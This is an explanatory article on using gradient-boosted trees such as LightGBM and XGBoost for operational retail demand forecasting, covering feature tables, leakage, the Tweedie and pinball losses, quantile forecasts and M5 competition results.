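# Tree-based models in operational demand forecasting: many features, categorical data and the case for choosing them

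## What operational demand forecasting requires

Demand forecasting means estimating how much of a product customers will buy in a future period. Shops, wholesalers, manufacturers and delivery firms use the estimates to decide what to order, how many people to put on a shift and how many lorries to send out. Operational demand forecasting is the routine, largely automated part of this work, in which a company forecasts many short, noisy sales series every day or week and software turns the forecasts into orders. For a long time the standard tools were exponential smoothing and ARIMA, two families of statistical methods that extend a single series from its own past. Many companies now use gradient-boosted trees, which are sums of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by those before it. The case for and against using them depends mostly on the task and its data.

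### The task and its scale

Suppose a grocery chain has to decide on Monday evening how many pots of strawberry yoghurt to send to one store. The lorry arrives on Wednesday morning and the next one on Friday morning, so the pots already in the store plus the new delivery must last through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. The store sells about six pots a day, or 18 over the three days. If the chain stocked exactly 18, the shelf would run empty in almost half of all such periods. It therefore plans for a higher level, say 26 pots, that demand should stay below with 95% probability. Such a level is called a quantile forecast. With 10 pots in the store, the order is 16, rounded to whole cases. Too high a forecast leaves pots to expire on the shelf, while too low a forecast leaves customers without yoghurt. The chain repeats this calculation every day for every item in every store.

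A weekly total would be of little use in operational forecasting. Dharmawardane, Sillanpää and Holmström (2021), in *High-frequency forecasting for grocery point-of-sales*, worked with a supplier of retail planning software that forecast weekly sales and split them into days with hand-made "week profiles". The profiles needed much manual input and monitoring, and errors in the split matter most for fresh food, which spoils within days.

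*Neural forecasting* (Benidis, Rangapuram and colleagues, 2020) defines operational problems as those where forecasts feed automated decisions at a scale and frequency that rule out systematic manual checks. *A Classification of Business Forecasting Problems* (Januschowski and Kolassa, 2019) distinguishes them from strategic problems, and *Forecasting with trees* (Januschowski, Wang and colleagues, 2021) restates the distinction. An operational problem has a large collection of series, each with a limited signal, while a strategic one has a few series with enough history to study individually. *Humans-in-the-loop forecasting* (Olavson, 2019) describes a strategic case, Google's data-centre capacity, which is a single global series planned years ahead. Analysts compare several forecasts built on different assumptions until the people who bear the consequences of an error agree on one.

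Walmart carries about 200,000 stock-keeping units (SKUs, the smallest product units a company tracks separately) and has more than 10,000 stores, which gives some 2 billion pairs of SKU and store, according to Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021) in *Wielding Occam's razor*. Dharmawardane and colleagues count only the 5,000 or so stores in the United States and arrive at almost 1 billion. Both figures assume that every store stocks every item, so the number of live series is presumably smaller. Still, at one second per forecast, a person would need 63 years to make 2 billion forecasts, working without a break. A chain with 20,000 items in 300 stores has 6 million pairs, which would take 69 days at the same pace.

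In their review, *Retail forecasting*, Fildes, Ma and Kolassa (2018) report that people typically override under 20% of forecasts in retail, compared with around 70% in manufacturing. One retail chain they discuss adjusted about a fifth of its forecasts and gained no accuracy. The method therefore has to find its own settings for nearly all series.

### The data

Daily sales of one item in one store are small numbers, often zero. Of 1,373 household cleaning items from a British supermarket, 861 were strongly intermittent, meaning they had no sales on many days (Fildes and colleagues). Sales volumes are also very unequal across items. Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026) calculated in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* that 11 to 21% of the items in six product categories of the American grocer Dominick's made 80% of unit sales.

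Recorded sales also differ from demand when a product sells out. If the yoghurt runs out at noon, the till may record four pots on a day when customers wanted seven. A model trained on that figure underestimates demand, so the next order shrinks and the shelf empties again. Meanwhile, the neighbouring brand looks more popular than it is because some customers bought it instead. The affected days are hard to identify and remove from the training data because retailers' stock records are often inaccurate, and a zero in the sales history may mean either no demand or no stock.

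The other inputs, called covariates or features, differ in how much of their data the forecaster has on the day of the forecast. Fildes and colleagues separate them into those the retailer controls, those for which it knows only the timing, and those it must forecast. The table adds two more groups, attributes and text.

| Kind of input | Examples | Available for the days to come? |
|---|---|---|
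| Retailer's own plan | price, discount, leaflet, display | Yes, if the plan holds |
| Calendar | weekday, Christmas, Easter, a cup final | Yes |
| Outside conditions | weather, rivals' prices, footfall (the number of visitors) | Only as another forecast |
| Attributes | brand, category, pack size, store format, region | Yes; many are labels without an order |
| Text | product descriptions, customer reviews | Descriptions yes, future reviews no |

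Testing a model with recorded outside conditions, such as the actual temperature last July, makes it look more accurate than it could have been at the time, when only a weather forecast existed. A fair test of a three-day-ahead sales forecast needs the weather forecast issued three days before, and in the experience of Fildes and colleagues, archives of such forecasts cost much more than records of the weather itself. Footfall is even harder to use because, although it follows sales closely, it must itself be predicted first.

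Promotions are known in advance but rarely repeat, so many have no exact precedent for the item being forecast. A chain can announce the same price cut on the shelf, in a leaflet or in an app, open it to everyone or only to cardholders, and run it for a day or for several weeks. *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition* (Kolassa, 2021) notes that marketers are inventive and describes two products in a European store whose promotions varied widely in length and effect. For one of them, the best-selling promotions were not those with the deepest price cuts.

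Operational forecasting must also handle missing and sparse data. In an example from Amazon given by Januschowski and colleagues, books have a binding type and video games have a platform, so in a table that includes both, each of these columns is empty for most rows. Text converted into numbers produces many columns that are mostly zero. New items have no sales history, so their forecasts can rely only on their attributes and the record of similar products. Delisted items have histories that stop when the items are withdrawn.

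### Classical methods and their limits

*Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025), a handbook, names exponential smoothing and ARIMA as popular methods for forecasting a series from its own past. Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the level of sales and moves it part of the way towards each new observation:

$$\ell_t = \alpha\, y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}$$

Here $y_t$ is the latest sale, $\ell_t$ is the new level, which serves as the forecast, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. Similar equations track a trend and a seasonal pattern. Petropoulos and colleagues count 30 variants, and software can choose among them automatically. The method is quick and hard to beat on steady series, but it cannot use price as an input. Suppose an item usually sells 10 a week, a promotion lifts one week to 40, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The forecast for the next, ordinary week is then 0.2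 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16, which is 60% too high. The formula also has no way to account for the next promotion in advance.

ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average. If the level of a series drifts, the method first replaces the series with its changes from one period to the next. It then predicts each value as a weighted sum of recent values and recent forecast errors. ARIMA with covariates, or ARIMAX, adds a linear regression that estimates, for example, how many fewer pots sell for each ten pence added to the price and how many more sell in a leaflet week. The forecast can then use planned prices and promotions, and this can work well with one price and two or three promotion types. *Forecasting with trees* reports that Amazon's researchers tried ARIMAX on products with little or no sales history and found that the covariates needed a great deal of preparation. Random forests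 (averages of many decision trees) did not need this preparation.

A regression fitted to a single series can have more covariates than observations. Suppose an item has 49 rivals in its category, and the data include six columns for each of the 50 items, such as price, depth of discount and display. The regression then has 300 covariates, but three years of weekly sales give only 156 observations. Least squares, the usual way of fitting a regression, chooses the coefficients that minimise the squared error, but 156 observations cannot determine 300 coefficients. There are at least 144 independent directions in which the coefficients can change without altering any fitted value. If the 156 rows are linearly independent, infinitely many sets of coefficients reproduce the history exactly, including its noise, and they can give different forecasts for next week.

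Features that always change together can make a linear model's forecasts unreliable. Suppose a chain has always run price cuts and special displays together, and sales rose by 10 pots each time. Coefficients of 10 and 0 for the price cut and the display fit this history, as do 5 and 5, or 30 and −20. If the chain then plans a price cut without a display, the three fits predict rises of 10, 5 and 30 pots.

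Shrinkage is one way out. The lasso, its best-known form in this field, adds a charge for large coefficients to the squared error:

$$\min_\beta \; \sum_t \left(y_t - x_t^\top \beta\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

The vector $x_t$ holds the covariates of week $t$, $\beta$ holds their coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty, which the forecaster usually chooses by testing on held-out weeks. Many coefficients become exactly zero, so the model keeps only a few covariates. In the example, the coefficients 30 and −20 now incur 50 units of penalty, while 10 and 0 incur 10, so the lasso rejects the extreme pair. But 5 and 5 also incur 10, and this item's history has too little information for the lasso to separate the effect of the price from the effect of the display. The lasso makes the estimates more stable, but it also pulls real effects somewhat towards zero. Fildes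 and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Ma, Fildes and Huang that used a multi-stage lasso on supermarket data. Including promotions of rival items in the same category improved the average absolute error by 12%, and including promotions in other categories improved it by a further 0.6%.

### Local and global models

Pooling adds data from other series, which shrinkage cannot do. If the chain has cut the price of another yoghurt without a display, that episode helps to separate the effect of a price cut from that of a display. *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes local methods, which estimate parameters separately for each series, from global methods, which estimate one set from all the series together. Fifty items in 100 stores over 156 weeks make 780,000 rows, which can support far more parameters than the 156 rows of a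 single series. The distinction concerns only the fitting, so a global model may still forecast each series independently of the others.

More rows do not always add information. If head office runs identical promotions in every store, pooling one item across 100 stores repeats the same 156 weeks of covariates 100 times, and the regression with 300 columns remains unsolvable. Pooling across items adds new combinations of covariates, provided the columns describe things the items share, such as the depth of the discount or the number of rivals on promotion, rather than the price of one named brand. A 2009 study by Gür Ali and colleagues, reported in the review by Fildes and colleagues, compared 30 methods on European grocery data. Pooling across both stores and product subcategories gave better predictions than pooling across either alone. Simple time-series methods did well in weeks without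 a promotion, while richer inputs improved forecasts substantially in weeks with one.

Pooling introduces bias. A linear model with one price effect for all products treats ice cream and salt alike unless the analyst adds terms for the difference. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Andrews and colleagues found in 2008 that giving each store its own coefficients did not make the estimated effects of price and promotion more accurate and improved forecasts only modestly. Lang and colleagues found in 2015 that store-specific coefficients helped considerably, but only when the price effect could also follow a curve instead of a straight line. A plausible reading is that differences between stores become useful when the model is flexible enough to express them, which would favor boosted trees because they can learn such differences from pooled rows.

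### Totals and the WRMSSE score

Retailers use forecasts of the same sales for several decisions. Stores order by item and day, while retailers plan promotions by item and week in blocks of six to twelve weeks and agree supplier terms for a year ahead (Iyer and Dabbeeru). The sales series therefore form a hierarchy, from one item in one store up to the whole chain. Bottom-up forecasting predicts only the lowest level and sums the results, so the totals always agree with their parts. Its weakness is that errors shared across the forecasts add up. Suppose 100 stores sell 10 units each and every forecast misses by about 2. If the misses are independent, they largely cancel, and the total of 1,000 is off by about 20, but if every forecast is 2 too low, the total is off by 200.

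Top-down forecasting predicts the total and divides it among the items. Fildes and colleagues find that it suits many similar series with little data, such as ice-cream flavours that share a summer peak too faint to see in any one flavour, while bottom-up forecasting suits items with their own promotions. A third approach, reconciliation, forecasts every level and then adjusts the results so that they add up, but it requires computing more forecasts.

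Judging a method on a hierarchy takes a score that can compare yoghurt in one store with the sales of a whole state. The M5 competition, a 2020 contest on daily Walmart sales of 3,049 items in 10 stores, used the weighted root mean squared scaled error, or WRMSSE. For each series $i$ with $n$ days of history and $h$ days to forecast (28 in M5):

$$\mathrm{RMSSE}_i=\sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}(y_{i,t}-\hat y_{i,t})^2}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}(y_{i,t}-y_{i,t-1})^2}}\qquad \mathrm{WRMSSE}=\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{RMSSE}_i$$

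The numerator is the mean squared error of the forecasts $\hat y$. The denominator is the mean squared day-to-day change over the history, counted from the first sale. Lower values are better, and a value of 1 means the errors are as large as those from predicting each day in the history by repeating the day before.

An item sold 2, 0, 1, 3, 0, 0, 2 and 1 units over the last eight days. The seven squared day-to-day changes are 4, 1, 4, 9, 0, 4 and 1, with a mean of 3.29. The forecast is 1 for each of the next four days, and actual sales are 3, 0, 0 and 1. The squared errors are 4, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 1.5, so the score is √(1.5 / 3.29) = 0.68. A forecast of zero for all four days would have scored 0.87.

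The weight $w_i$ is the series' share of sales revenue at its aggregation level over the last 28 days of history, divided by 12, the number of levels in M5. The single series of total sales has one twelfth of the total weight, as much as all 30,490 item-store series combined, so a method can improve its score considerably by forecasting overall sales well, even if the forecasts that drive store orders hardly change.

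### What a company asks of a method

A retailer would look first at accuracy at the level where it makes the decision. For stock, it also needs the range of likely demand, as in the yoghurt order. Exponential smoothing and ARIMA usually build this range by adding or subtracting multiples of a standard deviation from the mean, assuming normally distributed errors. Kolassa objects that this makes no sense for small counts. With a mean of 0.5 pots a day and a standard deviation of 0.8, the method predicts that demand will fall below −0.8 pots one day in twenty.

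Forecasts have to be ready before the orders go out. The 2022 paper by Januschowski and colleagues reports about 30 milliseconds per series for automatic exponential smoothing on weekly retail data. At that rate, 2 billion series would take 16,700 hours on one processor, or 17 hours on a thousand, which is too slow for a nightly run. The 6 million series of the smaller chain would take 50 hours on one processor, or one hour on fifty.

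Operational forecasts need to be stable, because a forecast that jumps between runs without new information makes orders jump too, and warehouses and suppliers have to absorb the swings. A model may also become less accurate over months as prices and habits change. Dharmawardane and colleagues tested TBATS, a relative of exponential smoothing that handles several seasonal cycles, and found that its daily forecasts for base sales stayed accurate for more than three months without refitting. They propose monitoring the errors and retraining the model only when the errors grow.

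Planners also want to know why a forecast came out as it did. Kolassa observes that among millions of forecasts a day a few will be badly wrong, and that a handful of these is enough to make planners distrust the system and start writing their own forecasts. Someone has to be able to trace such an error to its source, perhaps a promotion that the plan listed for the wrong week. This work is part of maintenance, and maintenance is easy to underrate when comparing scores. Olavson argues that the scarce resource in forecasting used to be computing time and is now mostly the time of the people who clean the data, construct the features and develop the models. A method that needs an expert to tune it can end up costing more than one that uses far more computing and runs unattended.

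## How boosted trees produce a sales forecast

A decision tree needs a table with one row per case and one column per input, so a forecaster first has to turn the sales histories into such a table. LightGBM and XGBoost, two common programs for boosted trees, treat every row as a separate case, regardless of the order of the days. The model can use a weekly pattern or a rising trend only if the forecaster adds columns that represent it.

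### From series to table

Each row usually represents one item in one store on one day, and the target, the number to predict, is that day's sales. The M5 data had 30,490 item-store series over 1,913 days, which gives 58.3 million rows before removing the days when an item was not yet on sale. All series go into one table to train a single, global model.

Suppose that on the evening of Monday 16 March 2026 the grocery chain wants a forecast for Thursday, the last day that Wednesday's delivery has to cover. The row for strawberry yoghurt in one store might look like this:

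| Column | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Item, brand, category, store | strawberry, brand A, yoghurt, store 17 | Labels |
| Weekday; days until Easter | Thursday; 17 | Calendar |
| Price relative to its eight-week average | 0.80 | Price plan |
| In the leaflet | yes | Promotion plan |
| Sales 3 days earlier (Monday 16 March) | 5 | Tills |
| Sales 7 days earlier (Thursday 12 March) | 7 | Tills |
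| Mean daily sales, last 7 days | 6.0 | Tills |
| Mean daily sales, last 28 days | 5.8 | Tills |
| **Target: sales on Thursday 19 March** | unknown until Thursday night | Tills |

The four columns of past sales are lag features. The relative price makes a pot of yoghurt and a bottle of wine comparable, since both can be 20% cheaper than usual. Januschowski and colleagues report in *Forecasting with trees* that the best M5 entries used much the same features: past sales, averages over time or over product groups, calendar columns and prices converted to percentages. Most of the successful teams added no outside data.

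The choice of lags matters because a tree cannot recover a pattern that its columns do not contain. *Automated univariate time series forecasting with regression trees* (Martínez and Frías, 2026) gives the example of a quarterly series that runs 5, 5, 5, 10 every year. A 5 may be followed by another 5 or by a 10, so a tree cannot reliably predict the next value from the previous quarter alone, but the value four quarters back predicts it perfectly. On 24,000 real quarterly series, a single tree's mean absolute scaled error (MASE) fell from 1.58 with one lag to 1.34 with four. MASE divides the forecast's average absolute error by that of a forecast that repeats the last season, measured on the historical data. For daily shop sales, the corresponding lag is seven days.

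### Direct and recursive forecasting

A forecast for Thursday made on Monday evening can only use sales up to Monday, because Tuesday's and Wednesday's sales aren't known yet. The same limit has to apply to every training row, even though the historical data includes sales from the days in between. Otherwise, the model would learn to rely heavily on the previous day's sales, which aren't available when the chain needs the forecast.

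Direct forecasting predicts each future day from data known on the day of the forecast, so no lag may be shorter than the horizon, the number of days ahead. For M5's 28 days, a forecaster can train 28 models, each using the shortest lags available for its day. Training one model for the whole period takes less computation, but that model can use no lag shorter than 28 days, so its forecast for tomorrow ignores the latest 27 days of sales. Training one model per week is a compromise between the two.

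Recursive forecasting trains a single model to predict one day ahead and feeds its predictions back in as inputs. In an example from Martínez and Frías with eight values and three lags, the forecast for day 9 uses days 6, 7 and 8, and the forecast for day 10 uses days 7 and 8 and the forecast for day 9. From day 12 on, all the inputs are forecasts. The method always uses the most recent data, but its errors can compound. If sales are level and a model puts each day 2% below the day before, its forecast is 43% too low after 28 days. Forecasts are also smoother than sales. A slow-selling item might have lags of 0, 0, 2 and 0 in the training rows but recursive inputs of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, a combination that may never occur in the training data.

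Future data can also leak into the table in less visible ways. A seven-day mean used to forecast Thursday's sales leaks if it includes Thursday. Dividing each item's sales by its average over the whole file, including the test weeks, also leaks, because the average is higher for items that sell well in those weeks. Januschowski and colleagues specifically warn that this kind of normalisation needs care. Leakage produces excellent test scores that the live system cannot match, so each test window needs its own set of columns, built only from data up to the day the forecast is made.

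### How boosting chooses each tree

A regression tree sorts rows by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the item is on promotion or whether it averaged fewer than 6.5 units a day last week. Each row ends in one leaf, and the tree assigns the same number to every row in that leaf. A boosted model starts from a constant, often the mean, and adds the numbers from hundreds or thousands of such trees.

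Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, derive how to build each new tree $f_t$. Let $l$ be the loss for one row, $y_i$ the actual sales and $\hat y_i$ the forecast so far. The new tree should make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_i l\big(y_i,\ \hat y_i + f_t(x_i)\big) + \gamma T + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_j^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of leaves and $w_j$ is the value of leaf $j$. The settings $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ charge for extra leaves and for large leaf values, much as the lasso charges for large coefficients. Since most losses are awkward to minimise exactly, the method replaces the loss with a quadratic curve around the current forecast. This needs only the first derivative $g_i$ (the gradient) and the second derivative $h_i$ of the loss with respect to the forecast. All rows in a leaf receive the same value, so the terms can be collected leaf by leaf, with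 $G_j$ and $H_j$ as the sums of $g_i$ and $h_i$ in leaf $j$:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{T}\Big[G_j w_j + \tfrac{1}{2}(H_j+\lambda)\,w_j^2\Big] + \gamma T$$

Each bracket is a parabola in $w_j$, and its lowest point gives the best leaf value:

$$w_j^* = -\frac{G_j}{H_j+\lambda}$$

Putting this value back into the sum shows that a leaf lowers the objective by half of its score, $S(G,H) = G^2/(H+\lambda)$, less the charge $\gamma$. When a leaf splits into a left part $L$ and a right part $R$, the objective therefore falls by a further:

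$$\text{gain} = \tfrac12\Big[S(G_L,H_L)+S(G_R,H_R)-S(G_L+G_R,\ H_L+H_R)\Big]-\gamma$$

The program starts with all rows in one leaf, computes the gain for every candidate threshold in every column, makes the split with the largest gain and repeats the search in each new leaf.

Suppose an item sold 2 and 3 pots on two days without a promotion, and 10 and 12 on two days with one. The starting forecast is the mean, 6.75, and the errors (sales minus forecast) are −4.75, −3.75, 3.25 and 5.25. Their squares sum to 74.75. With the loss $\tfrac12(y-\hat y)^2$, the gradient is the forecast minus the sales and the second derivative is 1. If $\lambda$ is zero, the best leaf value is therefore the average error of the rows in the leaf.

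One possible split is by promotion. On the days without a promotion, $G$ is 4.75 + 3.75 = 8.5 and $H$ is 2, so the leaf value is −4.25. On the promotion days it is +4.25. Adding these values in full would move the forecasts to 2.5 and 11 and cut the squared error by 72.25, to 2.5. (The gain formula gives half of this cut because the loss contains the factor ½.) If the days with sales of 3 and 12 were the weekend days, splitting by weekend would cut the squared error by only 2.25, so the program would split by promotion.

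Boosting then adds only a fraction of the tree's output, set by the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, the forecasts become 6.325 and 7.175. The next tree fits the remaining errors, and in this example each round reduces them by a tenth. After 50 rounds, the forecasts are 2.52 and 10.98. Small steps limit the influence of any one tree and leave room for later trees to use other columns.

The penalty $\lambda$ shrinks values most in leaves with few rows. With $\lambda = 1$, the leaf with two rows gets −8.5/3 = −2.83 instead of −4.25, while a leaf with 2,000 rows and the same average error would keep almost the full −4.25. Nested splits capture interactions between features. If the tree divides the promotion rows again by category, the model can predict a larger rise for yoghurt than for salt without the analyst adding a term for the difference.

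### Why many columns cost little

An exact search sorts every column and tries every value as a threshold. With 100 columns, the M5 table has 5.8 billion entries, and the search scans all of them for each level of each tree. Ke and colleagues (2017), in *LightGBM*, identify this full scan as a major reason earlier programs were slow on wide tables.

Current programs first group the values of each column into bins, commonly 255 of them. For each leaf, the program passes through the rows once and adds each row's $g$ and $h$ to the totals of its bin. It then computes the gain only at the boundaries between bins, which makes 25,400 candidates for 100 columns however many rows there are. When a leaf splits, only the smaller part needs a new pass, because subtracting its totals from the parent's gives those of the larger part. The work for a split is therefore roughly the number of rows in the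 smaller part times the number of columns, plus the short search over the bins. A bin number fits in one byte, according to LightGBM's documentation, so the M5 table takes 5.8 gigabytes instead of the 47 needed with eight-byte numbers. Bins make the thresholds coarser, but Chen and Guestrin found on a large particle-physics dataset that a binned search could match the exact one, given enough bins.

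LightGBM always splits the leaf with the largest gain, whatever its depth, while many other programs split all leaves at one level before going deeper. For the same number of leaves, LightGBM's method tends to give a lower training loss. On small datasets it may overfit, meaning that the trees fit noise in the training rows, so LightGBM lets users limit tree depth.

LightGBM can reduce the amount of data it reads by sampling rows. It keeps all the rows with large gradients, where the forecast is still poor, and a random sample of the rest. *Data-driven Day Ahead Market Prices Forecasting* (2025), a paper on electricity prices, gives the correction that keeps the totals right. If large-gradient rows make up a share $a$ of all rows and sampled rows a share $b$, the program multiplies the gradients of the sampled rows by $(1-a)/b$. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$, it reads 17.5 million of M5's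 58.3 million rows, and the multiplier is eight.

The other method is bundling, which merges sparse columns that are never filled in the same row. For example, if book bindings have codes 1 to 4, game platforms can take codes 5 to 10 in the same column without losing information. Finding the best set of bundles is computationally intractable in general, but a simple greedy method comes close. Ke and colleagues report that using both methods made training more than 20 times faster in the best case, with almost the same accuracy.

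### Scale, useless columns and missing values

A tree uses only the order of the values in a column. If the chain switches a price column from pounds to pence, the threshold moves from 0.90 to 90 and the same rows fall on each side. Lag features that range from 0 for a slow item to 5,000 for a best-seller therefore need no rescaling, whereas neural networks are often sensitive to the scale of their inputs. Dividing the target, sales, by each item's average does change the model, because with squared error a best-seller's large misses dominate the totals $G$.

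Trees rarely split on columns that carry no information, because such splits bring little gain. This protection weakens as leaves get smaller. With 1,000 columns of noise there are about 254,000 candidate thresholds, and in a leaf of 20 rows some of them will separate high sales from low by chance. A minimum number of rows per leaf, the penalty $\gamma$ and sampling a subset of columns for each tree all reduce the risk. Chen and Guestrin report that users found column sampling even more effective against overfitting than row sampling. Januschowski and colleagues describe finding useless columns by adding random ones and checking which real columns matter no more than these. Removing the useless columns makes training faster but does not necessarily improve accuracy.

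At each split, XGBoost tries sending all rows with a missing value to the left and then to the right, and keeps the direction with the larger gain. A new yoghurt has no sales from 28 days ago, so when a split uses that feature, its rows go in the direction that gave the better fit for other new items. LightGBM also handles missing values by default, but its *Advanced Topics* page describes a setting that treats zeros as missing. In a sales table, this setting would treat days with no sales the same as days with no record.

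### Random forests

A random forest also combines many trees, but it grows them independently. Each tree sees a random sample of the rows, considers a random subset of the columns at each split and predicts sales directly, and the forest averages the predictions. Averaging removes much of the noise in the individual trees, but it cannot correct a mistake they all share. Boosting corrects such mistakes round by round, but it will begin to fit noise if it runs for too many rounds.

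Opinions differ on how much tuning boosted trees need. Martínez and Frías chose forests for automatic forecasting because they work well with default settings, and left out boosting because it needs precise tuning. Januschowski and colleagues consider the defaults of LightGBM and XGBoost good enough for a competitive first attempt, and mention a LightGBM entry with very little feature construction that finished 59th in M5. The data probably explain the difference. Martínez and Frías fit one short series at a time, which leaves hardly any history for tuning, while M5 models have tens of millions of rows to draw on, enough to set aside several test windows.

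### Zeros and the Tweedie loss

Many rows of a sales table have a target of zero, and the loss function must suit them. Suppose that over ten days an item sells 0 six times, then 1, 1, 2 and 3. The mean is 0.7, but the median, 0, minimises the absolute error. A chain that followed a model trained on absolute error would therefore stop stocking the item. Squared error is minimised by the mean, but it penalises a miss of two units equally whether an item sells one a day or 100.

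The Tweedie loss keeps the mean as its aim and changes the weighting. For a forecast $\mu$ above zero and a power $p$ between 1 and 2 that the forecaster sets, it is:

$$L(y,\mu) = -\,y\,\frac{\mu^{1-p}}{1-p}+\frac{\mu^{2-p}}{2-p}\qquad\text{with}\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu}=\frac{\mu-y}{\mu^{p}}$$

The derivative is zero when the forecast equals the sales. For a group of rows that share a forecast, the average derivative is zero when that forecast equals the group's mean sales. The denominator makes the derivative smaller for items with larger forecasts. With $p = 1.5$, a forecast that is two units too low produces a derivative of −2 when the forecast is 1, and of −0.002 when it is 100.

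The loss comes from a probability distribution for the total of a random number of purchases, each of random size. If nobody buys, the total is exactly zero, so the distribution puts some probability at zero and spreads the rest over positive values. Sales of slow-selling items are distributed roughly this way.

In practice the trees predict the logarithm of $\mu$, which keeps every forecast above zero. Days with zero sales cause no problem, because the program never takes the logarithm of the sales themselves. Each leaf value changes the forecast by a percentage, so a leaf value of 0.1 raises it by 10.5% for slow sellers and best-sellers alike. This suits a model that pools items with very different sales volumes, because a promotion is more likely to raise sales by a similar percentage across items than by a similar number of units. Januschowski and colleagues note that M5 contestants found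 the Tweedie loss particularly effective.

### Quantile forecasts

The forecasts so far estimate the mean, but the yoghurt order needs the 95% level. The most direct way to obtain it is to train the trees on the pinball loss. For a probability $\tau$ and a forecast $q$:

$$\rho_\tau(y,q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q\end{cases}$$

At $\tau = 0.95$, forecasting one pot too few adds 0.95 to the loss, and forecasting one too many adds 0.05. The average loss is lowest when demand exceeds the forecast $q$ on 5% of days. The drawback is that covering M5's 28 days and the nine quantiles in its uncertainty contest takes 252 models, one for each combination of day and quantile. Because the models train separately, the 95% forecast can be lower than the 90% forecast for some items.

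The forecast must also cover the same period as the decision. The yoghurt order must last three days, and adding up three daily 95% levels gives too much stock unless the days always rise and fall together. For example, if daily sales are independent and follow a Poisson distribution (the standard model for random counts) with a mean of 6, the 95% level for one day is 10. Adding up three days gives 30, but the 95% level of the three-day total is 25. Training the model to predict the three-day total avoids the problem.

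A method that needs less computation starts from an ordinary mean forecast and adds a margin based on its past errors. If actual sales exceeded the forecast by more than 8 units in only 5% of held-out rows, the 95% level is the forecast plus 8. In this simple form, every item gets the same margin, which is far too wide for an item with a forecast of 0.3 and too narrow for one with a forecast of 200. Calculating a separate margin for each group of items reduces this problem.

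The level-set method lets the margin vary with the size of the forecast. In *Probabilistic Forecasting*, Hasson, Wang and colleagues (2021) sort the training rows by the model's forecasts and group neighbouring rows into bins, each with a minimum number of rows. If a bin holds 200 rows with forecasts between 1.8 and 2.0, the 95% level for a new forecast of 1.9 is the 190th smallest of the 200 actual sales figures in that bin. The other quantiles come from the same bin, so one model supplies them all. However, a steady item and an erratic one with the same mean forecast get the same range, even though the erratic one needs more stock.

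Hasson and colleagues applied the method to the forecasts of the winner of M5's accuracy contest, a combination of 220 LightGBM models, and compared the result with the five best entries in the separate uncertainty contest. They scored only the bottom level, single items in single stores, with a weighted pinball loss where lower is better:

| Quantile | Level-set method | Winner | Places 2 to 5 |
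|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.724 | 0.699 | 0.690 to 0.766 |
| 97.5% | 0.218 | 0.182 | 0.193 to 0.204 |
| 99.5% | 0.086 | 0.055 | 0.062 to 0.077 |
| Mean of all nine | 0.356 | 0.336 | 0.347 to 0.361 |

On average the method would have placed fourth among the six, a good result for something added afterwards to a finished forecast. But it was the worst of the six at 97.5% and 99.5%, the levels that set the safety stock of items that must not run out. This is probably because the bins contain the model's training rows, on which its errors are smaller than on new rows. Consistent with this, in tests on ten general tables, the method's nominal 90% ranges covered only 76% of cases in two of the smaller ones. LightGBM with the pinball loss did clearly better on a dataset of slow-moving parts (0.758 against 0.971), while the level-set method did better on electricity consumption (0.050 against 0.148).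 The evidence therefore favours the pinball loss for intermittent items at high service levels, though it requires more models.

### Forecasts beyond the range of the data

The main structural weakness of trees is that each leaf forecasts a constant. Suppose an item sells 100 units in its first week and 20 more each week, reaching 300 in week 11. A tree that uses last week's sales as its input may put weeks 10 and 11, with sales of 280 and 300, in its highest leaf and forecast their mean, 290. Sales in the next three weeks are 320, 340 and 360, but all three weeks fall in the same leaf, so the forecast stays at 290. Boosting does not help much, because once every input lies beyond the last threshold, the sum of the trees' forecasts is also constant. In a small example by Martínez and Frías, a tree trained on the series 1 to 10 forecasts 7, 7, 7 and 7 for the next four values.

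Pooling items in one training table reduces the problem, because if other items sell 320 or 360 a week, the model has leaves for those levels. But most of the rows in those leaves come from items that are not growing, so the forecast for a growing item will lag behind its sales unless another column identifies growth, such as the ratio of last week's sales to the mean of the last eight weeks. Pooling helps little with the chain's best-sellers, its total sales, or a discount deeper than any before it.

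The simplest remedy is to change the target by predicting the change from the previous value, or the ratio to or difference from a recent average, and then converting the result back. With three lags, each target in the series 1 to 10 is exactly 2 above the mean of its lags. The last three values average 9, so a model trained on that difference forecasts 11, then 12, and continues the trend. Martínez and Frías tested these versions on the 23,000 yearly series of M4, an earlier forecasting competition. In about 76% of these series, the test values went outside the historical range.

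| Target of a single tree | Mean MASE |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7.90 |
| Ratio to the mean of the lags | 4.56 |
| Change from the previous value | 4.02 |
| Difference from the mean of the lags | 3.39 |

On M4's yearly series, a random forest trained on the last of these targets scored 3.17, better than ARIMA (3.40) and exponential smoothing (3.44). On the quarterly series, where seasons also matter, the forest scored 1.20, slightly worse than the two classical methods (1.16 and 1.17). Because the yearly series are mostly trend, the gain for daily shop sales should be much smaller. Ratios also need care with slow-selling items. If an item sold one pot in the last 28 days, its daily mean is 0.036, and a single sale tomorrow becomes a ratio of 28.

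Some forecasters instead fit a separate trend and seasonal pattern to each series and train the trees on the residuals. März and Rasul (2024) argue in *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* that this works poorly for series without a clear trend, is laborious to maintain for many series, and loses the benefit of pooling data across series to estimate the trend.

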